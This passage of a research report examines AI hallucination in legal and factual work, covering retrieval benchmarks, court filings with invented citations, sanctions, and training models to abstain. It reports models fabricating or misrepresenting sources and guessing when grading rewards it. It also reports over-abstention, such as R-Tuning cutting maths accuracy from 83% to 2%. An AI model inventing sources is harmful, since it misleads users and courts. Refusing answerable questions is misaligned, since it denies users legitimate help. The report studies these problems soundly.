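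Opus 4.5's 33.0% error rate is a share of claims, while Westlaw's 33% in 2024 was a share of answers, so the two figures are not equivalent. At Opus's rate, an answer with five claims would have an 86% chance of containing at least one error if errors were independent. Opus was not necessarily worse than Westlaw's tool, though, because HalluHard required more citations and used stricter rules.

Both models date from late 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several more. Newer models were among those with near-perfect results on the Thai test when using search, but these results don't show how accurately the models described the sections they found.

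### What search fixes and what it leaves

For research questions, Fan and colleagues reported false references and unsupported content separately. A claim can have both problems, so the last column subtracts the false-reference rate from the overall hallucination rate. This gives the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

| Model | False reference | Content not supported | Real reference, unsupported claim |
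|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 from memory | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking from memory | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the false references for both Opus and GPT-5.2. It also halved the share of claims in which Opus misrepresented a real source. That share barely changed for GPT-5.2, so nearly all of its improvement came from making fewer false references.

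One reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. They could find a paper's title and perhaps its summary, then fill in the details from memory. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Opus cited more encyclopaedic sources, which are easier to read online. Opus's lower error rate may therefore come partly from its choice of sources, as well as from more careful reading.

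Checking whether each source exists is less useful to users when the chatbot can search. Without search, this check would have caught up to 46% of Opus's hallucinated claims on research questions. With search, it would have caught at most 24%, because most of the remaining errors were in descriptions of real sources.

### Later answers and longer reasoning

Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine rose as the conversations continued. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, since a model takes the whole conversation as input for each new answer. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning later repeated 34 of the 166 false references in its first answers. Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

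Most false references did not reappear, so direct repetition may explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In the legal conversations, the model that wrote the follow-ups had instructions to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles. In programming, where follow-ups often narrowed the task to fixing one function, hallucination rates fell over the conversation.

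The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned before answering legal questions from memory:

| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | not tested | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.8% |

A little reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but it did worse at the medium setting than at the low one. More reasoning made almost no difference to Opus or to DeepSeek's model, which had a rate of 55.7% with reasoning and 56.4% without.

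One possible reason is that models tend to write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more. The number of different sources in Opus's sampled claims rose from 734 at the low setting to 1,073 at the high setting, so users also have more to check.

### When the user supplies the document

A model given the document itself doesn't have to find it, but may still answer questions that the document doesn't address. Roig (2026) tested 35 open models for this in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses.

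Roig's software first created a database of fictional facts, then used templates to turn them into documents. Every question therefore had a known answer that no model could have learned in training, and software could grade the models' answers without a model judge. Some were trap questions about something that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document left out. In legal work, a similar trap would be to ask for the late-payment terms of a contract that has none.

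These figures are the share of trap questions that received an invented answer. A token is a word or piece of a word, and 32,000 tokens is roughly 24,000 English words.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
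| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented answers, and the median model invented answers to about a quarter of the trap questions. Rates usually rose with document length. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens invented answers to at least 10% of the trap questions, although GLM 4.5 was not among them. As GLM 4.6 shows, a model can accept a very long document and still be unreliable with it, so it may be safer to supply only the relevant part of a large case file.

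These figures cover only the traps, which are questions about things that aren't in the document. Someone who asks only about things that are in it won't encounter this error. But a model that is good at finding facts in a document may still invent an answer when the fact is missing. At the setting with its best overall accuracy, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the questions about single documents correctly and invented answers to 53% of the traps.

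Roig chose the most favourable settings for each model, so ordinary users could see higher rates of invented answers. One setting was temperature, which controls how much chance affects word choice. People often set it to zero to make answers more factual, but in slightly more than half of the combinations Roig tested, a higher temperature produced fewer invented answers.

The test included no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and documents made from templates are tidier than real court files. People can also ask for more than the documents contain, as Renze did by requesting a personal memory every day.

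### Agents that search in several steps

In a legal agent, a model plans a task, calls search tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. This lets it correct a poor search, but a mistake in one step can affect later ones. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 18 legal agents on 3,414 tasks in Chinese law in *LexAgentHallu*.

They divided errors into 27 types. Nineteen concern the law or the facts, such as inventing a statute, missing an exception or applying the wrong deadline. The other eight concern the process, such as misreading a search result or forgetting something from earlier in the task. An AI model judged every step and the final answer, using checklists that legal experts had reviewed.

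The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a standard agent framework called ReAct, made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs. A run with an error could still end in a correct answer, and some of the errors, such as omitting a relevant fact, are not hallucinations in the usual sense.

The rate is also very sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because an error of any type counts and there are so many types. If all 19 legal and factual error types applied to a task and the judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it would find at least one error in 62% of error-free runs.

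The tasks were also unusually hard. Zhou and colleagues kept questions with fixed answers only if six other models had failed them in all four attempts. All 18 systems in the main comparison were agents, so the results don't show whether searching in several steps reduces errors compared with answering from memory.

GPT-5.4 made process errors in 46% of runs with LawThinker, an agent framework designed for legal work, and in 67% with Plan-and-Execute, a general one. But it made legal or factual errors in about 90% of runs with either. Organising the steps better seems to have made the process more reliable without improving the model's understanding of the law.

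Errors often remained even when the final answer was right. On questions with fixed answers, an average of 68% of runs that reached the correct answer contained at least one legal or factual error, and 37% contained a process error. Someone who needs only the answer may not be affected, but a lawyer who copies the agent's reasoning into a brief would copy those errors too.

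## How many court filings contain invented citations, and how have courts responded?

By 23 November 2026, the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin had found 2,334 court cases involving material that AI had made up, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of affected filings is unknown, because nobody seems to have checked a random sample. Courts often respond with a warning, but they have also thrown out claims, suspended lawyers and, in one US case, ordered payments of more than $110,000.

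### What Charlotin's database includes

Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, started the database in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on hallucinations in court. He finds cases through tips, searches, and software that extracts details from decisions.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. He also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, which he describes as a judgment call. He leaves out fake citations invented without AI, and AI-written filings in which no court found a problem.

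In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a January 2026 entry, the court warned a plaintiff without establishing whether his brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin's checking software found at least two.

The database had 116 entries on 25 May 2025 (Willison, 2025). It had 690 by 16 December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025) and about 712 by the end of that month (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). On 10 October 2026 it had 2,184.

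### Who makes these errors

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found that 1,492 of the 2,184 entries in the October version (68%) came from the United States. Of these, 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The American share is probably too high. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is especially strong because court information is easier to get there.

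In the UK, a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases on 28 October 2026 (Lee, 2026). A few days later, The Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service had cited an imaginary case to the High Court in London, and that two judges had called her explanation "unsatisfactory" (excerpted in guestposter, 2026). The newspaper understood that the imaginary case came from an AI answer to an internet search. Most of the other British incidents it had seen that year involved people without lawyers, often in employment tribunals.

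Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, looked more closely at the lawyers. For *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn), she took 114 US cases from the database, dated June 2023 to October 2025, and looked up the firms involved:

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 or more lawyers | 11 | 9% |
| Government office | 2 | 2% |

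Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcies and family disputes.

These figures don't show that lawyers in small firms are more likely to file fake citations. Pfefferkorn describes the US profession as dominated by small firms, so they would account for many of the cases even if all lawyers were equally careless. Comparing the rates would require the number of filings from firms of each size. Her explanation is still plausible, because a lawyer who works alone has less time and no colleague to check a draft, and the same pressures make a chatbot attractive.

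Courts identified ChatGPT most often, in 18 of the 34 cases where Pfefferkorn could find a tool's name. A year later, Vaquill found it in about 57 of 117 entries. These counts are weak evidence about ChatGPT's accuracy, because it may be the tool most lawyers use. Vaquill also found products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis, in 30 to 40 of those entries. In most of the lawyer cases, nobody recorded which tool produced the citations.

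### Which errors courts find

*AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* (Burton) covers 342 US cases up to October 2025. Invented cases or citations appeared in 91% of them, and more than half of those also contained another kind of error.

Many filings also cite real authorities for things they do not support. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) found this error in 933 of the 2,203 matters it counted in the database in October 2026, or 42%. The two percentages can't be added or used to measure a trend, because one filing can contain both errors and the samples differ.

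However, there are other signs of a shift. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). This would fit the retrieval tests, in which false descriptions outlasted false references. Because false descriptions are also harder to spot, the 42% figure is more likely to be an underestimate than the 91% figure is.

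### Why the total is not a rate

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented US cases involving AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million cases filed in US courts since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. Clio sells software to law firms, and the comparison makes the problem look very small.

Both numbers are wrong for this purpose. Many of the 40 million cases will have ended without anyone filing a brief that cites earlier decisions, so they could not have contained a false citation. The 955 are only the cases in which somebody caught one. For an invented citation to reach the database, an opponent or the court has to check it, the judge has to mention it in a decision, and Charlotin has to find that decision. The database therefore misses invented citations that a judge ignores without comment, or that are in cases the parties settle first.

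Lawyers often miss fake citations in the other side's filings. In the year to June 2026, courts admonished several for failing to notice or report them, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026).

Attention also affects the total. A judge who has read about fake citations is more likely to check for them, and people who know about the database send Charlotin cases. eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explained the growth in 2025, because the extra searching should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. The early totals have stayed low. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted only 11 US cases from 2023 and 37 from 2024. This is a reasonable argument against better searching as the explanation, but judges may also be noticing more fake citations, and later searches can't find the ones that no judge noticed at the time.

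### Is the number now falling?

Robert reports that the database contains 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He also told Robert that, all things considered, he doesn't think there are that many cases.

Some of the decline will disappear as he finds more decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, so 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. At the end of December 2025, the database listed only about 712. He therefore added about 230 older cases after the year ended, equal to a third of the earlier total. The drop from the second quarter to the third was only 14%, so late additions could easily erase it.

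At the pace of its first 54 days, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases. Late additions would have to nearly double that number to match the third quarter, so a real fall is likely, though it is too early to say how large.

Better models are a plausible cause, since the newest ones almost never invent statutes in the Thai test. More careful checking by lawyers could also have contributed. But some fake cases may have been replaced by misrepresentations that courts don't notice, which would reduce the count without making filings more accurate.

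### What it would take to measure a rate

To find the true rate of invented citations, researchers would have to draw filings at random from court records, including filings whose citations nobody had questioned. They would then have to check every citation in a full commercial database and read the cited passages. They would also need a sample from before ChatGPT, because people made citation errors then too.

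Measuring how often briefs contain invented cases would require a large sample. If 1% of briefs contained one, researchers would need about 1,500 briefs to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. If the rate were one in 1,000, 1,500 briefs would probably contain only one or two examples. Estimating separate rates for lawyers and self-represented litigants would require even more briefs.

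Nobody appears to have published a study of how many court filings contain invented citations. The closest is *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), which estimates how many self-represented plaintiffs use AI. It examines 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, filed in US federal courts between 2018 and 2025 in civil rights cases and a category called "other statutory".

Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots use often and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before chatbots existed, so he measured how much the share of high-scoring complaints rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints written without a court form, and by 4.3 points among those written on forms, where there is less room for AI-written prose.

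The 13.9% figure probably underestimates AI use, because the test may miss people who edit a chatbot's draft or use it only for research. Cohen-Sasson did not check whether the citations were real, so the figure is not an error rate. He found that the flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in other recent complaints.

The extra citations didn't seem to help. Among complaints that had reached an outcome, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. This doesn't prove that AI made the complaints worse, because people with weak claims may be more likely to use it.

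The study also suggests one reason for the growth of Charlotin's database. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.3% of federal civil cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards, excluding prisoners' petitions. As more plaintiffs represent themselves, the number of false citations will rise even if each person is no more likely to file one.

### Warnings, fines and suspensions

In an early copy of Charlotin's database, the 50 newest decisions date from 9 to 23 January 2026, and 21 of them ended in a warning. Courts warned self-represented litigants in 16 of 28 cases and lawyers in five of 21. In several other cases, the court had only ordered the person to explain what had happened, or Charlotin recorded no outcome.

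Fines are less common and mostly small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US lawyer cases, with a median of $3,000. A court or disciplinary body had imposed a professional sanction in 116. These are some of the stronger responses recorded by Vaquill and Charlotin:

| Case | Date | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado | November 2023 | Lawyer suspended for a year and a day, with all but 90 days replaced by probation |
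| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon federal court | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204, the largest US total in a case involving a lawyer |
| *Peters v. Banner Health*, Texas federal court | January 2026 | Recommendation to dismiss a self-represented plaintiff's case permanently |
| *Kaufman v. Upton*, Massachusetts federal court | January 2026 | Lawyer referred to the bar for possible discipline |
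| *Hodges v. Meridian Waste*, Florida federal court | January 2026 | $7,000 in costs, and an order to tell bar associations or law students about the experience |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | June 2026 | $2,500 fine for each lawyer and a six-month suspension from practising before the court |

Courts may order a lawyer who files false material to pay the other side's legal fees for dealing with it, which can cost far more than a fine. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a Florida case in which the fees came to more than $85,000. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute removed a California lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

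Courts often care as much about how lawyers respond once an error is discovered as about the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. The lawyer in *Crabill* found the fake citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. In *Couvrette*, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a brief but left in the legal claims those cases supposedly supported, which the court called a cover-up. A lawyer in a New York appeal, *LeTennier*, told the judges that 90% of his citations were accurate. He had filed many of the 23 fake ones after learning of the problem, and the court fined him $5,000 for them, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

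Using a reputable product is not a defence. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer's staff had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit warned in April 2026 that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". But courts don't punish every mistake. In *Gharavi v. Google* (January 2026), a federal judge in California refused to sanction a lawyer who had taken a non-existent case from Bloomberg Law, because the error was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

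### Errors in judges' own orders

Demir notes that the documented cases also include judges' own orders. These are a small group, since only about 20 of Vaquill's 1,492 US entries involved neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, and those include prosecutors and expert witnesses as well as judges.

An invented case is more serious in a court order than in a brief, which an opponent and a judge see before it has any effect. An order takes effect at once, and the losing side may have to appeal to correct it. Other lawyers may also cite the order in good faith. Even a judge who never uses AI has to check citations, because the fake case can come from a party's brief.

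### New rules

US lawyers were already responsible for everything they sign. Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules imposes that duty in federal courts, and the American Bar Association advised in July 2024 that lawyers who use AI must check its work. The newest state measures mostly spell this out for citations:

| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Filings must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited | Adopted by the state Supreme Court in May 2026 |
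| California | Courts must have policies on generative AI that deal with hallucinated output | In force |
| California | Lawyers would have to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate | Proposed by the State Bar |
| Texas | People who sign filings would state that the citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed |

The Florida wording comes from UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), and Demir describes the other three as of October 2026. The California policies govern the courts' own use of AI, so they don't give filers a new duty.

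The Texas proposal is the most explicit about the errors that a simple lookup misses, because it names quotations and holdings.

According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring everyone to certify how they had used AI, but decided against it. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit imposed a certification requirement only on the sanctioned firm, for two years.

### Do sanctions deter?

When ChatGPT's fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca* made the news in 2023, Willison expected the publicity to put other lawyers off making the same mistake. He later called this naive. Langham's figures for the United States show what happened instead:

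| Year of case | Cases | With a monetary sanction | With a disciplinary referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | not given | not given |
| 2024 | 37 | not given | not given |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 (19%) | 59 (11%) |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 58 (9%) | 21 (3%) |

Some judges have concluded that mild penalties don't work. In a February 2025 case in Indiana, *Mid Central v. HoosierVac*, the court justified a heavier sanction by saying that lesser ones had been "insufficient to deter the conduct". Liu and colleagues see this as part of a wider escalation, but Langham's figures don't show courts punishing people more often. The share of cases with a monetary sanction was half as high in 2026 as in 2025. The 2026 share may rise, because courts often decide on a penalty months after they find the error, as the two *Couvrette* orders show.

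Neither the increase in cases nor the recent decline proves whether sanctions work. The use of AI grew enormously during the increase, and without sanctions there might have been even more false citations. The decline could reflect improvements in the models. A better test would compare similar courts before and after one of them began to impose heavy penalties, using a random sample of filings from each. A count of published decisions wouldn't work, because a strict judge may also look harder for errors and write about more of them.

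Five of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, and courts criticised one of them in four cases within 30 days. This is some evidence that penalties do not strongly deter lawyers. But these lawyers may be unusual, and the one with four cases had little time to learn from the first penalty.

Deterrence should be weakest for self-represented litigants. A threat works only on people who know about it, and courts have found that many litigants without lawyers don't know that AI can invent cases. In Cohen-Sasson's study, 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in his sample, so most of them could not have received a previous warning.

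### The burden on people without lawyers

Liu and colleagues argue that increasingly harsh sanctions would hurt self-represented litigants most, because they depend most on AI and are least able to check it. The federal courts' record system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 a search. The researchers expect some of these litigants to stop using AI if they risk a serious penalty and have no reliable way to check citations, while lawyers would continue to benefit from it.

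Most people can meet a duty to confirm that a case exists, but a duty to cite it accurately is harder to meet because a person with no legal training may misread a holding even with the full opinion available.

A Canadian tribunal could reasonably tell a litigant that checking an AI's citations took only "a simple search", because the free database CanLII covers every jurisdiction in Canada. Liu and colleagues point out that American courts can't assume checking is that easy.

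Judges already seem to take these difficulties into account, since they mostly gave self-represented litigants a warning in the January 2026 decisions. But a warning is not guaranteed. In *Peters*, the court recommended taking away the right to bring a claim, which can be much worse than a $3,000 fine for a lawyer.

Leniency also has a downside for the other side, which has to search for cases that don't exist, whoever cited them. The other side may be paying a lawyer by the hour to do this, or may not have a lawyer either.

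Better instructions would avoid some of this conflict. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) recommends that courts' guides for self-represented litigants explain hallucinations, possible penalties and how to check a case. New Jersey's December 2024 guide did not mention AI.

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes another proposal, by Shay Elbaum, to require everyone to attach a copy of any unpublished decision they cite. Someone who couldn't find a copy would learn before filing that something was wrong. The rule wouldn't stop every invented citation, because the lawyers in *Mata* submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. It could also prevent a litigant from citing a real decision available only in a paid database.

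## Can a model be made to say that it does not know?

People without lawyers would have far fewer citations to check if chatbots declined to cite a case when they didn't know one. Training can make a model abstain more often, and in the best results it prevents many wrong answers for each correct answer lost. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cut a small model's wrong answers to factual questions from 53% to 21%, while its correct answers fell by only one percentage point. Instructions alone do much less. In an October 2026 legal test, six generative models could answer "none of these" but still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the cases where the right one was missing.

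### Scoring that makes guessing costly

Ordinary grading rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question, so a model can adjust to it. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence the user requires.

If an answer has a probability *q* of being correct, its expected score is:

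*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when *q* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points, and one error cancels out nine correct answers. A model with an 80% chance of being right about a docket number should then say that it doesn't know, while a model with a 95% chance should answer:

| Required confidence (*t*) | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 80% likely to be right | Expected score if 95% likely to be right |
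|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19.00 | −4.00 |

The 2025 version of the paper lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version. The row for 0.5 corresponds to the net score in AA-Omniscience.

India's engineering and medical entrance exams have used penalties like these, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add an "open rubric", in which the question states how the grader will treat errors. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a bold or a cautious model scores best. Stating it lets a single model decide whether to guess or abstain based on the penalty. They also describe an equivalent version that gives *t* points for abstaining and deducts nothing for errors, which they consider easier to understand.

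The rule helps only if the model can estimate *q*. Suppose that *t* is 0.9 and a model estimates its chance of being right at 95% when the true chance is 70%. It will answer and lose an average of 2 points per question.

### Training with penalties

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, software marks each one, and training makes the answers with better marks more likely. The marks usually distinguish only right from wrong. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave abstentions a mark of 0 and errors a penalty. They trained separate versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with different penalties and tested them on 2,538 difficult maths problems. Some of these figures follow from the published ones:

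| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% | 95.8% |

The penalty of 1 removed about five wrong answers for each correct answer lost. Raising the penalty to 10 reduced errors by another 3.5 percentage points but reduced correct answers by 25 points, so about seven correct answers were lost for each error avoided. That is still worthwhile for someone who considers an error ten times as bad as a correct answer is good, but it would frustrate a student checking homework.

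A penalty can also be too high. On logic puzzles, a smaller model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 20 ended up declining every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles for a time, then only 10%, while still declining over 95% of the hard ones. This recovery suggests that the model had learned which puzzles to avoid and had not simply lost the ability to solve them.

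The researchers also tried putting each question to the most cautious version first and passing it to a less cautious one whenever that version abstained. When this chain left out the version trained with no penalty, it got 88.5% of the maths problems right and 6.9% wrong. The version trained with a penalty of 1 did about as well on its own.

### Training on examples of "I don't know"

Unlike a maths problem, which contains everything needed to solve it, a question about a birthday contains nothing that helps a model work out the date. Wei and colleagues used factual questions, which are closer to what people ask about other people and court cases. They trained the models on only one of four collections of questions and tested them on all four.

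They compared their penalty training with an older approach called R-Tuning, which dates from 2024. In their version of it, the model first answered each training question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, the researchers replaced the correct answer in the training material with "I don't know", and then trained the model to imitate the result. They also tried training on correct answers alone, as well as reinforcement learning that gave abstentions and errors the same bad mark. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

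| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 15% | 38% |
| Examples of correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| Examples that include "I don't know" (R-Tuning) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 47% | 37% |
| Rewards, same mark for errors and abstentions | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Rewards, abstentions marked above errors (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 49% | 60% |

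R-Tuning cut Llama's wrong answers by more than a third, but the answers Llama still gave were no more likely to be right than before (last column). Declining questions at random would have worked just as well. R-Tuning made a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, better at choosing which questions to answer, but that model also lost more than half of its correct answers.

Training a model to abstain can make it abstain even on questions it is able to answer. On school maths problems, which were not part of the training, R-Tuning made the model abstain 91% of the time and cut its accuracy from 83% to 2%. With TruthRL, accuracy on the same problems rose slightly, to 85%.

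Training on correct answers alone raised the share of wrong answers to 75%. Wei and colleagues think this is because the model learns to give answers that go beyond what it knows. A chatbot trained on more correct biographies would therefore also need testing on people those biographies leave out.

TruthRL gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. When the researchers raised the abstention reward to 0.5 in a test with retrieval, wrong answers fell from 19% to 16%, but correct answers also fell, from 57% to 51%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the size of the abstention reward controls this trade-off.

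Wei and colleagues tried giving a model extra credit during training for abstaining on questions it could not answer, but the results were slightly worse. They had identified those questions before training, and a model's knowledge changes as it trains. *KARL* (2026) also argues that fixed rewards make poor use of opportunities to teach abstention, and proposes rewards that account for the limits of the model's knowledge.

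Wei and colleagues' two models are small and date from 2024. Leading companies rarely explain how they train their models to abstain, so it's unclear how much of the improvement in recent chatbots comes from such penalties.

### A level of caution that the user can set

Training a separate model for every penalty is impractical, and a lawyer and a quiz player may use the same chatbot. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model for all penalties by putting a randomly chosen *t* in each prompt and using the matching penalty. But the model abstained about equally often whatever *t* was, and it declined to answer too many questions even when errors carried no penalty.

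*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for the failure. Suppose a model tries a question four times, answering wrongly twice and abstaining twice. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the marks are −1, −1, 0 and 0. With a penalty of 9, they are −9, −9, 0 and 0. The usual training method subtracts the average from each mark and then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the marks are. Both sets of marks become −1, −1, 1 and 1, so in this case the larger penalty has the same effect on training as the smaller one.

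He and colleagues left out the division. The largest penalties could then have dominated the training, so the team gradually scaled down all the marks for high values of *t*. This scaling doesn't change whether answering or abstaining is better, because it multiplies every mark for a question by the same number.

As the target accuracy *t* rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that the resulting model, a version of Qwen3-4B, declined rose from about 19% to 49% on average across eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

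The model did much worse on obscure facts than its overall average. On SimpleQA, it fell short of its targets by an average of 38 percentage points, about the same shortfall as a model that got only 8% of its answers right whatever the target. On AA-Omniscience, the average shortfall was 26 points. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, did only slightly better on SimpleQA, falling short by 37 points. Both models had been trained to follow a rule about confidence, but their confidence was badly wrong on this kind of question.

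Wu and colleagues had more success with a different approach, in which the model gives a probability *p* that each answer is correct and other software decides whether to show the answer. The reward is 2*p* − *p*² for a correct answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it gives a probability of 60%, but only 0.20 if it gives 100%.

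A 4-billion-parameter model was trained this way on maths. On SimpleQA, its stated confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer questions correctly. This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can learn to judge its own answers in one subject and apply the skill in another. But a model that is usually wrong can be well calibrated just by giving nearly every answer a low probability, which is little help to someone who wants a person's birthday.

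### Instructions to abstain

Users can't retrain a chatbot, but they can tell it not to guess. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on 11 leading models of the time, with questions from school maths, medical exams and graduate-level science. The prompt allowed the models to abstain, stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error, and told them to maximise their score. They typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 10% error rate and a penalty of 100, a model would average about −9 points per question, while never answering would score 0.

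Instructions had a much larger effect on GPT-5-mini. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test, it almost stopped abstaining when told that abstaining earned nothing. But that instruction encouraged guessing, and it may be easier to turn off a habit of abstaining learned in training than to create one with a prompt.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had false premises or no known answer, and others left out essential information. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog but omits the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. A request for a biography of David Brown would raise a similar problem if it didn't say which David Brown.

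The models did well on questions that nobody can answer and poorly on most of the others. Size made almost no difference. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion adjustable numbers, abstained about as well as the one with 8 billion. The models abstained more often, without many more needless refusals, when the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, described the situations in which to abstain. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness.

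Most of these questions test whether a model notices that a question has no answer, not whether it notices that it doesn't know the answer, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether it would admit to not knowing a birthday or docket number. The model judge that identified abstentions agreed with human graders only 88% of the time.

### Does reasoning make abstention worse?

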